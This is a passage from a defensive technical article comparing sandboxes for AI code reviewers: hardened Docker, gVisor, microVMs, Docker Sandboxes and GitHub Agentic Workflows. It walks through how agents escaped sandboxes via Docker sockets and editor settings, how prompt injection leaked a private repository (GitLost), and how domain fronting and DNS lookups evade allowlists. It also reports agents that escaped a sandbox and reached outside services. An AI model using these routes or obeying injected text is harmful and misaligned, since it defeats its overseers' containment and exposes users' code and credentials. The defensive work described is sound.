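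Pillar tested Docker, but build services, local databases and cloud command-line tools can create the same problem. Putting the agent in a container does not solve it if the container has access to the host's Docker socket, which people sometimes pass in so that the agent can build container images. The agent can then use the host's daemon to start a second container with fewer restrictions.

### Disagreement over what counts as a flaw

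Pillar sent nearly the same Docker report to three vendors, who responded differently. Cursor treated the behaviour as a high-severity flaw and fixed it. OpenAI agreed that it was unintended but declined to give it a vulnerability number because Codex denies access to such sockets unless the user's settings allow it. The Gemini CLI team did not consider it a bug. Pillar's overview lists the issue as fixed, and The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* credits three vendors with patches, but Lisichkin's account mentions a fix only from Cursor.

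OpenAI has a fair point about its defaults. Codex keeps network access off unless the user turns it on, so most sessions were not exposed. The Gemini CLI team's answer is weaker, because documenting a risk does not reduce it for users who already rely on the sandbox to protect their files.

Google acknowledged both Antigravity findings as valid, but The Next Web reported that it had not patched either one. Google lowered the findings' severity because an attacker would have to deceive the user or get them to trust a repository containing a prompt injection. That condition may make an attack unlikely for developers who work only on their own company's code. But a reviewer of public pull requests routinely opens strangers' files, so an attacker can meet the condition by submitting a pull request.

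Pillar sells software that monitors for this kind of handover between programs, so it has an interest in describing the problem as widespread. The fixes and bounties from Cursor and OpenAI independently support several of its findings, but they don't show how often attackers exploit these flaws.

### One disposable environment for everything that opens the files

Pillar suggests that vendors run editor helpers under the same limits as the agent and ask before an agent creates anything that the host will run automatically. Users cannot make those changes themselves, but they can put Git, the editor's helpers and the agent together in one disposable container or virtual machine with no valuable credentials inside. A hostile setting may still start a program, but the program stays in that environment whichever component starts it.

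A process on the host can make the initial Git clone and copy it into the sandbox, as with the sealed container for RuboCop. After that, nothing on the host should run Git in that folder or open it in an editor to look at the results, because code inside the sandbox may have changed the settings stored there.

The environment must also have no access to privileged services on the host, such as Docker through its socket. If a project's tests need Docker, the team can run a separate Docker service inside a disposable virtual machine. An attacker who takes over that service controls only that virtual machine.

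When the review ends, the host should keep only the review comments and perhaps a log, both as text, and destroy everything else. The host must treat that text as if the attacker wrote it, just like linter output from a sealed container. This restriction limits a reviewer little, because it was only meant to produce comments.

The rule is much less convenient for a developer who has asked an agent to fix the code and wants to keep the edited files. If the host and the environment share the project folder, the host's editor could run whatever the agent wrote. (The next section compares shared and copied workspaces.) It is safer to export the changes as a diff, read it, and apply it to a clean clone on the host.

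An ordinary Git diff leaves out the `.git` folder, and usually virtual environments too, since most projects tell Git to ignore them. The diff can still contain hooks, MCP servers, editor tasks and installation scripts. The developer can have a program reject changes to those files, or accept changes only in listed source folders. Either rule will sometimes block legitimate work, such as adding a dependency, which the developer then has to review by hand. The source code in the diff can also be hostile, so the tests should run only in the disposable environment until someone has read the changes. The developer also has to reinstall dependencies and rebuild the project on the host, because copying the agent's versions would bring in unchecked files.

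## Hardened containers and virtual machines: two documented setups and what they isolate

A team that wants a disposable environment for its reviewer can copy one of two documented setups. Anthropic's deployment guide gives a Docker command for a hardened container, which lacks most of the powers an ordinary container keeps. Docker Sandboxes, Docker's product for coding agents, starts a small virtual machine for each agent. Both setups run the whole agent inside the boundary, so its built-in tools cannot end up outside it the way RuboCop did at CodeRabbit.

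### The container command, setting by setting

A program must make a system call to the kernel to open a file or send data. Linux has roughly 340 system calls, by shayon.dev's count. The kernel restricts a container's processes with namespaces, which give them their own view of files, processes and network connections. It also splits the administrator's power into separate permissions, called capabilities, which it can withhold one by one. A filter called seccomp rejects chosen system calls, and control groups cap memory, processor time and the number of processes.

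| Setting in Anthropic's command | Kernel feature | What it stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `--cap-drop ALL` | Capabilities | Reconfiguring the network or mounting disks, even as the container's administrator |
| `--security-opt no-new-privileges` | A flag that child processes inherit | Gaining power by starting a program that runs with its owner's privileges, such as `sudo` |
| `--security-opt seccomp=...` | System-call filter | Reaching kernel flaws through calls the reviewer does not need |
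| `--read-only` | Read-only root file system | Tampering with the reviewer's own programs |
| `--tmpfs` for `/tmp` and `/home/agent` | Size-limited file systems in memory | Leaving files behind for the next review |
| `--network none` | Network namespace | Sending secrets out, or connecting to internal databases |
| `--memory 2g`, `--cpus 2`, `--pids-limit 100` | Control groups | Using up the host's memory and processors, or starting processes without end |
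| `--user 1000:1000` | User IDs | Acting as the administrator inside the container |
| `-v` for the code, read-only | Mount namespace | Changing the code under review, including its Git settings |
| `-v` for a proxy's socket | Mount namespace | Nothing by itself; it is the container's only way to reach other machines |

By default, Docker gives every container its own process namespace, so code that looks through `/proc` finds only the container's own processes. In Microsoft's attack on Claude Code's GitHub Action, this would have hidden a key held by a program on the host, but not one held by Claude Code, which would have been in the same container.

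The profile the team supplies determines which system calls seccomp blocks. Docker's default profile blocks about 44 and allows around 300. A team that knows which linters it runs can block many more, but a linter's next version may need one that the profile blocks.

Both temporary file systems use the `noexec` option, which stops the kernel from directly starting a program stored there. This does little to stop an attacker, because an interpreter such as Python can still read a script from the same folder and run it. It interferes more with legitimate tests, because Go and Rust projects compile their tests into a program and then start it, and every writable folder in this container forbids that. The command as written suits a reviewer that reads and lints code. To run compiled tests, a team has to allow execution in one temporary folder, which loses little protection because the team should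 assume that hostile code will run anyway.

Anthropic also suggests mapping the container's administrator to an ordinary user on the host, which limits the damage if code escapes the container, and keeping the container's shared memory separate from that of other containers.

Docker's privileged mode can undo most of this hardening. Developers sometimes use it because a tool in the container needs one extra capability, but according to shayon.dev, the mode also removes the seccomp filter, all capability restrictions and the limits on devices. Granting only the missing capability is safer.

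### Read-only mounts and temporary folders as an allowlist

A container starts with the files in its image, a file system that the team builds beforehand. The host's files are absent unless a `-v` setting adds them. In Anthropic's command, the reviewer can read the image and the code, and can write to the two temporary folders. The container therefore limits both reading and writing to an allowlist, whereas Claude Code's built-in sandbox did so only for writing.

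The temporary folders exist only in memory and disappear when the container stops. The read-only mount also prevents the attacks that Pillar demonstrated, in which an agent changed a project's settings and a program on the host later ran them. If a reviewer has to edit the code, an overlay file system can record its changes in a separate layer, which a person can inspect, apply or discard.

An allowlist is only as good as its entries, and a repository can contain secrets. Anthropic warns about these:

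- `.env` files, which often hold API keys and database passwords
- `.npmrc` and `.pypirc`, which can hold tokens for package registries
- Google Cloud service-account files
- private keys, in files ending in `.pem` or `.key`

Anthropic's list also includes logins for AWS, Google Cloud, Azure, Docker, Kubernetes and Git. These are normally stored in the user's home directory, so mounting that directory would expose all of them.

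How the code reaches the container affects which secrets the reviewer can read. A developer who mounts their working folder also shares files that Git does not track, usually including `.env`. A fresh clone contains only what somebody committed, which is already public if the project is. Git keeps old versions, so a clone of a private repository may include a key that someone committed by mistake and later deleted. If the clone URL contained an access token, Git may also have saved it in the clone's configuration. The host should remove the token before the container starts, and can leave out the history if the reviewer does not need it. Anthropic suggests copying in only the source files required.

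### What a flaw in the shared kernel means

Processes in a container make system calls to the host's kernel. If a permitted call reaches a flaw in that kernel, an attacker may be able to take control of the kernel and the host. Namespaces, capabilities and filters give no protection after that, because the kernel enforces them.

In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) counted about 3,500 published Linux kernel vulnerabilities in the 24 months to May 2026. They did not work out how many an attacker could reach from a container, and many probably concern drivers or features that are unreachable from a hardened one. The figure is still a good reason to install kernel updates promptly on a machine that runs untrusted code.

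The program that sets up the container can also have flaws. Docker, Kubernetes and other platforms use runc, which creates the namespaces, mounts the files and starts the first process inside the container. Runc normally runs with administrator privileges on the host. In November 2025, Aleksa Sarai of the Linux company SUSE announced three flaws in runc that he and other researchers had found. SecurityWeek reported that attackers could use them to escape a container and gain administrator access to the host.

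All three flaws let an attacker trick runc while it was running. Linux exposes some of its controls as files, and runc covers the sensitive ones so that a container cannot use them. In the first flaw, an attacker could replace an expected file with a link at the right moment, and runc would give the container write access to whatever the link pointed to. CNCF, the foundation that oversees Kubernetes, describes a second flaw of the same kind in the way runc sets up the container's console (*runc container breakout vulnerabilities a technical overview*, 2025). The third redirected runc's writes to the wrong control file, which also bypassed the additional security modules that some Linux systems use. CNCF gives a severity of 7.3 out of 10.

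The third flaw was a more sophisticated version of one from 2019, according to OSV's *GHSA-cgrx-mc8f-2prm* (2025). Andronchik and Lokhmakov also found related flaws from 2023, and classified 13 of the 16 vulnerabilities in runc's history as escapes. A team that relies on runc should therefore expect more escape vulnerabilities.

Because these flaws take effect during set-up, a reviewer's exposure depends partly on who chooses the container's contents and settings. An attacker who submits a pull request has little influence over runc if the reviewer always starts the same image with the same options, but much more if it builds and starts containers from files in the pull request.

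A flaw announced in June 2026 also required a malicious image. Sarai (2026) rated it low severity in *CVE-2026-41579*. An image with a misleading link could make runc delete files with one specific name on the host, or create a fixed set of links in a folder the attacker chose. According to Docker's *CVE-2026-41579*, the way Docker assembles images prevents the attack, but users of Podman and containerd, two other container tools, were exposed.

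Fixes do not reach every machine at the same time. Debian's *CVE-2026-41579* listed the runc packages in two released versions of Debian as vulnerable when only the development versions had the fix. For the November 2025 flaws, Docker's own packages included the fixed runc, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that Ubuntu had decided not to fix the standard runc package in its 24.04 release because the change was too intrusive. Two teams running the same container command on Ubuntu 24.04 could therefore have had different protection, depending on where they got runc.

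### gVisor: a kernel that runs as a program

gVisor, an open-source project from Google, keeps the container format but stops most system calls from reaching the host's kernel. It intercepts them and passes them to a program called the Sentry, which carries out around 200 Linux system calls itself. If the reviewed code asks for the time or opens a network connection, the Sentry does the work that the kernel would otherwise do. A separate process, the Gofer, handles files, so the Sentry has no direct access to the host's disk.

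The Sentry still needs the host's kernel for some things, but a filter limits which system calls it can make. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted 84 permitted calls. An attacker would first have to exploit a flaw in the Sentry, then break out of its process using only those calls. The Sentry is written in Go, which prevents many of the memory errors common in the Linux kernel's C code.

Some programs do not work under gVisor because it lacks certain newer system calls, and others run slowly. Anthropic estimates that pure calculation barely slows down, simple system calls take about twice as long, and programs that constantly open and close files can take 10 to 200 times as long.

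Code reviews open and close many files. Package managers unpack thousands of small ones, and linters then read the project one file at a time. Suppose a review normally spends one second on this, so that 200 reviews a day spend about 3 minutes. If gVisor made this work 10 times slower, those reviews would spend 33 minutes on it, and if it were 200 times slower, they would spend 11 hours. Few projects are likely to come near the upper figure, but the range is wide enough that a team should time its own linters under gVisor before deciding.

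### Virtual machines: a second kernel

In a virtual machine, the reviewed code makes its system calls to a guest kernel that no other machine uses. The processor keeps the guest's memory separate from the host's. An attacker who takes over the guest kernel controls the virtual machine but must still escape it to reach the host.

To escape a virtual machine, code has to get through the virtual machine monitor, a program on the host that imitates the disks and network cards the guest expects. The monitor is far smaller than a full kernel. Amazon's Firecracker, a monitor for microVMs, leaves out most of the devices that an ordinary virtual machine offers, so there is less to attack. In Anthropic's version of this setup, the virtual machine has no network card and communicates with a proxy on the host through a special socket.

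Anthropic cautions that virtual machines are not automatically safer than gVisor, because their security depends on the hypervisor and the emulated devices. Two Firecracker vulnerabilities published in 2026 support this. One let a guest write outside the permitted memory in Firecracker's host process, and the other let an attacker overwrite host files through Firecracker's start-up tool. Public advisories rate the first 8.7 out of 10 for severity and the second 6.0. Andronchik and Lokhmakov note that nobody had published a complete takeover of a host using either one.

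### The cost of starting a sandbox

According to Anthropic, Firecracker can start a virtual machine in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MiB of memory. For 200 reviews a day, startup would add at most 25 seconds of waiting in total. Running all 200 at once would add about 1 GiB of memory, a small fraction of the 400 GB they would need if each had the 2 GB that Anthropic's container command allows.

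The overhead rises if a reviewer creates a new sandbox for each command. The table compares one sandbox per review with 50 per review, at 200 reviews a day. The Firecracker figure is Anthropic's upper limit. The others come from *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), which presents a lighter sandbox of the same name. The paper's own benchmarks covered only Sandlock and Docker.

| Isolation | One start | One per review | 50 per review |
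| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sandlock | 6 ms | 1.2 seconds | 1 minute |
| Firecracker | 125 ms | 25 seconds | 21 minutes |
| gVisor | 200 ms | 40 seconds | 33 minutes |
| Docker without administrator rights | 300 ms | 1 minute | 50 minutes |

CodeRabbit's sandboxes take about 0.7 seconds each to start, or 140 seconds in total for 200 reviews, but that covers little more than an empty environment. Installing a project's dependencies usually takes much longer. Some platforms shorten the wait by installing everything once, saving the state of the virtual machine, and restoring a copy for each job. They have to save that state before any untrusted code runs, or one pull request could affect all later reviews.

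At one sandbox per review, start-up time is no reason to prefer a container to a virtual machine.

### Docker Sandboxes

Docker Sandboxes runs each agent in a microVM on the developer's computer. Inside the microVM, the agent can use `sudo` to get administrator rights and install any software. Docker's *Isolation layers* explains that the product relies on the hypervisor for isolation rather than on limiting privileges inside the virtual machine. Anthropic's container has to remove those privileges because the processes inside it share the host's kernel.

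Each virtual machine contains its own Docker Engine, the service that builds and runs containers, so a project's tests can start containers without access to the host's Docker socket. Pillar's researchers used that socket to read a user's home directory. A hostile test that takes over the inner engine controls only the virtual machine it was already in.

The weakest point in the default configuration is the project folder. Docker offers three ways to provide one.

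| Workspace | What the virtual machine receives | What hostile code can do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct mount, the default for `sbx run` | The current folder, with permission to write | Change Git hooks, editor tasks and build files that the host may run later |
| Clone | A read-only view of the repository and a private copy to edit | Read everything in the repository's folder, including an untracked `.env` file |
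| Mountless | No project folder | Read and change only what someone copies or downloads into the virtual machine |

In a direct mount, the agent's changes appear on the host immediately. Docker advises users to treat them like a pull request from an untrusted contributor. The agent can also change a file outside the mounted folder if the project contains a hard link to it (a second name for the same file).

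Clone mode prevents those changes, but code in the sandbox can still read the whole repository folder through a read-only view. A token in the repository's Git configuration is therefore probably readable, even though the private copy gets its own configuration and Docker states that credentials in the original stay on the host. For a stranger's pull request, the safest of the three setups is a sandbox with no host folders mounted and a fresh clone inside.

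Other connections to the host remain. By default, Docker Sandboxes forwards the user's SSH agent, a helper program that holds login keys. Code in the sandbox cannot copy the keys, but it can use the agent to sign data or log in with them. The code can also put text on the host's clipboard, which a user might then paste into a terminal. Local MCP servers run on the host with the user's permissions. A reviewer needs none of these, so a team should switch off SSH forwarding and register no local MCP servers.

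According to Docker's *Default security posture*, the virtual machine also keeps its contents after it stops, including installed packages and changed settings, until the user deletes the sandbox. Unless the user deletes it after every review, code from one untrusted repository could tamper with the review of another.

Docker blocks outgoing connections unless a rule allows them, but its suggested rules are broad. On first use, it asks the user to choose one of three presets: Open, Balanced or Locked Down. Balanced allows connections to AI providers, package registries, code hosts, container registries and common cloud services. Since version 0.35.0, Balanced has included every address under Azure Blob Storage, Microsoft's file-storage service, according to Docker's *Local policy*. Docker warns that another entry, `*.googleapis.com`, covers many services besides AI.

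Anyone can rent storage from Microsoft or Google, so an attacker could receive stolen files at an address that the Balanced setting permits. Claude Code's web-fetching tool had the same problem with Hugging Face. The Locked Down setting blocks all network access, including access to the model, and the team then allows the few addresses its reviewer needs.

### Five products compared

Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested five sandbox products with their default settings. They ran 28 checks for details of the host that code inside the sandbox could read, such as the processor model or disk serial numbers. They also searched public records for flaws in the underlying software that could let code escape, and checked how up to date each product kept that software.

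| Product | Isolation | Host details exposed | Escape flaws in 24 months | Version of the isolation software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arrakis | microVM (Cloud Hypervisor) | 1 | 1 | Unchanged for 471 days |
| E2B, self-hosted | microVM (Firecracker) | 0 | 2 | Unchanged for 399 days |
| microsandbox | microVM (libkrun) | 0 | None published | Updated every one to three months |
| gVisor | Kernel in a program | 2 | 0 | Current |
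| Daytona | Container (runc) | 10 | 4 | Current |

Daytona's row is not a fair measure of a hardened container, because the product started its containers in privileged mode and customers could not add a seccomp filter or several other protections without changing its source code. However, some of the details it exposed, such as the kernel version, would be visible in any container.

The microVM products had a stronger boundary but were not always better maintained. Arrakis stayed on one version of Cloud Hypervisor while 12 newer releases came out, one of which fixed a flaw with a severity of 8.9 that could let a guest escape. E2B's self-hosted version had gone at least 44 days without the fix for Firecracker's memory flaw. Daytona, which had the weakest boundary, received its runc fixes through Docker.

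Counts of published flaws are hard to interpret because people find more flaws where they look harder. libkrun has no published flaws, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no academic study of it and no public fuzzing (automatic testing with large numbers of unusual inputs), so they treat its safety as unmeasured. gVisor's record is better evidence of safety, because it had no escape flaws in the period despite continuous public fuzzing. Its developers also tend to release a fix months before they announce the vulnerability.

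The comparison assumes one organisation running untrusted code on its own machines. It applies to a team reviewing pull requests to its own project, but not to a company like CodeRabbit, which must also protect its customers from each other. Andronchik and Lokhmakov declined to give an overall ranking.

### How strong the boundary needs to be

The attacks on CodeRabbit, Claude Code's GitHub Action and the coding agents all worked without exploiting a flaw in the kernel or runc. Against attacks like these, a hardened container with no secrets and no network is enough. If the team also keeps its kernel and runc up to date, an attacker needs a flaw that nobody has fixed yet to escape the container, and few people would use one to reach a machine that holds only a copy of a public repository.

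An attacker has more reason to use a valuable kernel flaw when the host holds more. CodeRabbit's key gave write access to private code across tens of thousands of installations, and an attacker might well use such a flaw to get it. According to shayon.dev, ordinary Docker is adequate for code that a team has written and reviewed itself, but untrusted code on shared machines should run in gVisor or a microVM.

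Finding such flaws may also be getting easier. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) cites an OpenAI agent that found a chain of vulnerabilities, escaped its sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, though no one had intended it to. An injected prompt could make a capable AI reviewer attempt the same kind of attack.

Wang and Zheng argue for lighter protection on a developer's own computer, because an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute and developers often lack the administrator rights that other tools need. Their tool, Sandlock, confines each command with Landlock and seccomp, and a supervising program decides the cases that depend on what the command does. Python, Node.js, `make` and the test tool pytest ran in it without changes. All ten of their checks on forbidden files, connections and resources gave the right result, but the checks covered intended behaviour and did not test resistance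 to a determined attacker.

Sandlock can also give each step of a job different permissions. A reviewer could run its linters with access to the code but no network, and pass their output to a step that can use the network but cannot open the code. The linters could still send misleading text to the next step, as Wang and Zheng acknowledge.

Sandlock's threat model excludes kernel flaws and deliberate attempts to exhaust the kernel's resources. For hostile code on machines that several customers share, the Sandlock paper says that "a microVM remains the right answer". A reviewer can combine the two approaches, using a virtual machine to protect the host and a light confinement tool such as Sandlock inside it to separate the steps of a review.

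Isolation protects only people who use it, and in Prasakis's survey of 68 users of coding agents, 26 (38%) currently used a sandbox, while 35 (51%) never had. Of those who never had, 60% had not considered it and about a quarter thought the benefit was not worth the effort. Current and former users most often complained about networking, having to set up their tools again, and sharing files with the host.

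Prasakis recruited respondents through personal contacts, a start-up community and university forums, and calls the results informal. A third of them worked in security, so sandbox use may be even rarer among developers in general.

SideKernel, the microVM sandbox that Prasakis built in response, gives up some protection for convenience. It automatically gets write access to the current folder and makes any network port opened inside the sandbox available on the host. In Prasakis's own tests of 23 convenience features, SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and three other microVM products passed 12.

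Convenience matters less for an automated reviewer, because an engineer configures the reviewer once and every pull request then goes through the same sandbox automatically. This removes much of the reason to accept a weaker boundary.

A virtual machine or gVisor is the better default for running code from strangers. A hardened container is a reasonable choice when its host machine is disposable and holds nothing of value. A container inside a disposable CI runner shares a kernel only with that runner's one job, so an attacker who escapes the container gets whatever else is on the runner. If a credential proxy also runs there, the attacker gets its keys too, so the proxy should run on a different machine.

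## GitHub Agentic Workflows: network allowlists, withheld credentials and delayed writes

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs coding agents on CI runners, and GitHub designed it assuming that an attacker may take control of the agent. A maintainer describes a task, such as reviewing pull requests, in a Markdown file. A compiler turns the file into an ordinary GitHub Actions workflow that runs Claude Code, Codex or Copilot. The product has been in public preview since June 11, 2026, according to GitHub (2026).

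By default, every program in a GitHub Actions job can read the same secrets and connect to any server. GitHub therefore divided the work among several containers and jobs, according to its *Under the hood* (2026). The part that reads untrusted text should have no credentials and no way to change anything on GitHub. The table is based on GitHub's *Security Architecture* as of May 2026.

| Part | Job | Access |
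| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent container | Runs the agent and its commands | Read-only |
| Firewall | Sets the network rules and starts the agent container | The runner's network settings |
| API proxy | Forwards calls to the model | The model key |
| MCP gateway | Starts each MCP server in its own container | The GitHub token, keys for other MCP servers, and Docker's control socket |
| Detection job | Asks a model whether the agent's output is safe | No write permission |
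| Output jobs | Carry out approved writes | Permission for one kind of write each |

The first four parts share one runner. The detection and output jobs start after the agent finishes, each on a new virtual machine if GitHub hosts the runners.

### One review comment, from diff to pull request

Suppose the code in a stranger's pull request opens a file and never closes it, and the AI reviewer should point this out. The maintainer's workflow file gives the reviewer read-only permissions and lists one kind of write, comments on lines of code. GitHub blocks any write the file does not list. By default, a run can post up to ten of these comments, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*.

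The pull request starts the workflow, subject to the same trigger rules as any other GitHub Actions job. An early step takes the text people have typed into GitHub, neutralizes @mentions and HTML tags, removes links to unlisted domains, and cuts off anything beyond half a megabyte or 65,000 lines. GitHub says this step covers titles, descriptions and comments but doesn't mention files in the repository, so a hostile instruction in a README probably reaches the agent unchanged.

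The agent then starts in its container and gets the diff from GitHub's MCP server, which runs in a separate container with the GitHub token. The agent sends the diff to the API proxy, which adds the model key and forwards the request. The model detects the unclosed file and calls a tool for adding a review comment.

The tool stores the comment without posting it to the pull request yet, and returns an identifier that confirms only that it has recorded the request. When the agent exits, the detection job gives the stored output to another model, which looks for leaked secrets, malicious changes and policy violations. If that model rejects the output, or the detection job fails, the workflow stops without posting anything.

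If the output passes, a final job with permission to write to pull requests checks the type and number of requested writes, then posts all the line comments as one review. Fixed filters remove recognisable credentials and unlisted links from the output. The final job doesn't need to run the stranger's code, because a comment is only text.

An attacker who takes over the agent therefore has no GitHub write token to steal. In RyotaK's attack on Claude Code Action, by contrast, the model could read credentials that an attacker could exchange for a write token. An attacker can still make the reviewer in GitHub Agentic Workflows post ten misleading comments.

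This protection depends on which writes the maintainer lists. These can include pushing code to a pull request's branch, approving a waiting workflow run and merging a pull request, which is experimental. An agent that reviews strangers' code should have none of these. Maintainers can also give the agent direct write permissions or add custom jobs, but GitHub describes these as "separate trust boundaries", so the usual checks may not cover them.

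### How the firewall handles a connection

*Security Architecture*, a December 2025 document from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, describes how the firewall filters web traffic. When a program in the agent's container opens a web connection, packet rules redirect it to Squid, a proxy in a neighbouring container. Squid connects to the site if its name is on the allowlist and returns an error otherwise.

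Further packet rules on the runner block traffic that would bypass Squid, including other protocols such as SSH. If Squid crashes, web connections fail rather than bypass it.

The packet rules matter because a program can ignore its proxy settings. Most common tools follow these settings, but Anthropic notes that the `fetch` function in Node.js does not by default, and a hostile program can ignore them on purpose. If a sandbox only configures a proxy and leaves the network open, such a program can connect directly. GitHub's rules redirect that traffic. In Anthropic's hardened container, which has no network, the direct connection fails.

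By default, the allowlist covers basic infrastructure such as certificate services, package mirrors and some Microsoft sites. GitHub's *Network Permissions* explains that maintainers can add single domains or ready-made groups, such as the package registries for Python. Allowing a domain also allows all its subdomains, which is risky if the domain belongs to a hosting company that gives customers their own subdomains.

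The same allowlist controls which links GitHub keeps when it cleans text. If a maintainer permits a domain so that the agent can download packages from it, the agent can also put links to that domain in its comments.

### What a domain allowlist cannot see

An HTTPS connection normally begins with an unencrypted message in which the program names the site it wants. Squid reads this name without decrypting the rest. A hostile program can use domain fronting to get around the allowlist, naming a permitted site in the unencrypted message and a different site inside the encrypted request. If both sites use the same content delivery network, that network may pass the request to the second site. Anthropic warns that its own sandbox runtime has this weakness by default.

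A domain filter also cannot distinguish a download from an upload. Permitted package registries and code hosts therefore carry the same risk as the cloud storage that Docker's Balanced preset allows. Hostile code could include the attacker's own login and use it to upload a private repository to one of these sites, and Squid would record a connection to an approved domain.

DNS lookups can also leak data, because the domain name being looked up can contain stolen data. The December 2025 rules allowed lookups only through trusted servers, by default Google's, and GitHub Next presented this as protection against leaks. The restriction prevents the agent from contacting an attacker's DNS server directly. But a public DNS server forwards queries for names it has not cached to the server responsible for that domain, which the attacker can run.

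OpenAI reported in September 2026 that one of its research agents had used name lookups in this way to reach an outside chatbot from a training sandbox. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) cites this case as a reason to do all lookups outside the sandbox. GitHub's May 2026 document says the agent's container can send traffic out only through Squid, so GitHub may have closed this route. A team can check by trying to look up an unlisted domain from inside the container.

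Filters can also have flaws. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reported one in Vercel Sandbox that could let agents send data past its allowlist. Vercel had not yet patched it at the time of the report.

These gaps matter most to a company reviewing its own private code, because the repository itself may be worth stealing.

### Decrypting traffic at the proxy

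A proxy can close some of these gaps by decrypting each request, checking it and encrypting it again before sending it on. It can then permit one organisation's pages on GitHub and refuse the rest of the site. It can also identify the real destination of a request that uses domain fronting, search uploads for known secrets, and add a key to a request for almost any web service.

To do this, the proxy has to present its own certificate in place of each website's, and each container image has to be configured so that every program in it trusts that certificate. Programs that accept only one particular certificate stop working. The proxy also has access to every password and file in the traffic it decrypts, so a flaw in it exposes more than a flaw in a proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic.

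GitHub Next chose Squid without decryption because it required no changes to the agent's programs and kept their traffic encrypted end to end. GitHub now offers decryption, which is off by default.

Even when traffic is decrypted, an attacker can leak a secret through a permitted site by encoding it so that a search misses it, or by using an ordinary feature of the site, as Meged did with Hugging Face's download counters. A shorter allowlist avoids more of these problems with less effort. A reviewer that gets the diff through an MCP server and installs no dependencies may need no general web access.

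### Keys the agent can use but not read

GitHub's API proxy is a credential proxy that doesn't decrypt the agent's web traffic. The agent sends an unencrypted request to the proxy's address on the runner, and the proxy adds the key and sends the request to the model provider over HTTPS. Claude Code has a setting that supports this. For other services, Anthropic suggests a tool that passes requests to a program outside the sandbox, which logs in to the service. GitHub's MCP gateway follows this pattern.

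A credential proxy mainly prevents attackers from stealing the key, which researchers did at CodeRabbit. Code that takes over the agent can still use the key, but only while the job runs.

During that time, though, the proxy can't distinguish the agent's requests from those of a hostile test the agent started. GitHub warns that its API proxy "should not be treated as a separate caller-authentication boundary" for code in the agent's container. Such code can send the model any request at the project's expense. If the provider's service can also fetch web pages, the code could have it fetch an address containing stolen data. The provider's servers would then send the data to that address, bypassing the firewall.

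A proxy can reduce this by accepting only the kinds of request a review needs and limiting how many it forwards. Anthropic recommends checking that an agent cannot use a permitted service to trigger further network requests. The key should have as few permissions as possible, since anyone inside the container can use them through the proxy.

GitHub wrote in March 2026 that it wanted agents to have no access to secrets. Its May document is more cautious and says that GitHub creates the API proxy "when supported by an agent", so a team using a less common agent should check where its model key is.

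### GitLost: private code in a permitted comment

In July 2026, the security company Noma published an attack called GitLost, which misused this kind of access. According to The Next Web's *'GitLost'*, Noma's researchers opened an issue in a public repository with a request hidden in ordinary text. The agent read a file from one of the organisation's private repositories and posted its contents in a public comment.

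The workflow's token could read the private repository, and the agent was supposed to write comments, so the attack did not require it to read a key or connect to a forbidden site. A filter for credentials can miss the contents of a private README because they may look nothing like a password. GitHub had safeguards against such requests, but a small change in wording got past them.

The Next Web reported that no code fix existed. Noma had suggested that GitHub add a warning to its documentation about sharing keys between repositories, but GitHub had not done so. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) instead attributes the leak to a misconfigured workflow. Both are partly right. Nobody knows how to make a model reliably ignore a hostile request, but a token that could read only the public repository would have prevented this leak.

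GitHub also has a filter that limits which repositories an agent can see through the MCP server or GitHub's command-line tool. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that a second setting can hide content written by people the project has not approved. The second setting is of little use to an agent that reviews strangers' pull requests, because the agent has to read what strangers write. The agent should still use the first setting to see only the repository under review.

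### Weak points on the runner

An attacker who escapes from the agent's container through a kernel flaw reaches the runner, where the API proxy and MCP gateway hold their keys. The previous section advised against this arrangement. On GitHub's own runners, the damage is limited because the output job, which has the write permission, runs later on a different virtual machine. The attacker would get the model key and whatever the GitHub token can read.

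A flaw in the MCP gateway could have the same result without a kernel flaw. The gateway handles the agent's requests and has access to Docker's control socket, which it uses to start containers. An attacker could use that socket to take over the runner. GitHub acknowledges that its other protections may fail if someone compromises the firewall, the gateway or the software that runs the containers.

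In December 2025, the agent could use the Docker socket. A script rewrote the agent's Docker commands to keep new containers behind the firewall, but GitHub Next warned that an escape to the host might still be possible and recommended gVisor or a virtual machine for truly untrusted code. GitHub's March 2026 diagram shows the socket connected to the gateway instead of the agent.

GitHub's descriptions of the agent's access to files are inconsistent. In March 2026, GitHub wrote that the agent had read-only access to the runner's files, with empty temporary folders covering selected paths. A month later, GitHub's *Agentic Workflow Firewall* described agents as having "full filesystem access". The May document describes a "more permissive" mode for agents that need the runner's installed programs. This mode makes system folders read-only but lets the agent write to the home directory and `/tmp`.

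Hostile code could read any credentials that an earlier step saved in the home directory. It could also change the settings that Git or a shell reads at startup, and a later step of the same job might then run the attacker's code outside the container, much as in Pillar's attacks on editors. If a company reuses its own runners, instead of discarding them as GitHub does, a changed file could persist into the next review. On either kind of runner, the job should contain no unnecessary credentials, and no steps should run on that machine after the agent exits.

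The detection job can miss attacks because it relies on a model, as the classifiers in the Friendly Fire section did. By default it uses the same AI engine as the agent, with instructions to look for threats, and it reads output that an attacker may have influenced. Maintainers can add conventional scanners for credentials and suspicious code, but these cannot detect a dishonest review comment.

The agent has no write permission regardless of what the detection model decides, so a wrong verdict lets through only writes that the workflow already permits. An attacker might also benefit from a correct rejection, because text that makes the detection job reject the output would stop the review from appearing. A project should therefore never treat a missing review as approval.

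### Tracekit Box: a decision at every exit

Tracekit Box, an open-source system that Ghosh published in October 2026, gives a job fewer routes to the outside than GitHub's design does. It runs each job in a Firecracker microVM with no network card, and everything that enters or leaves the microVM passes through a program on the host. This program sends a request to a second program, called the signer, before a command starts from the host, a connection opens or a changed file reaches the project. The signer applies a set of rules and signs a record of the decision.

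| | GitHub Agentic Workflows | Tracekit Box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isolation of the agent | Container on a CI runner | microVM with no network card |
| Connection to an unlisted site | Refused | Waits up to two minutes for a person to approve it |
| Domain lookups | Allowed through trusted servers in December 2025 | Made by the host, and only for permitted sites |
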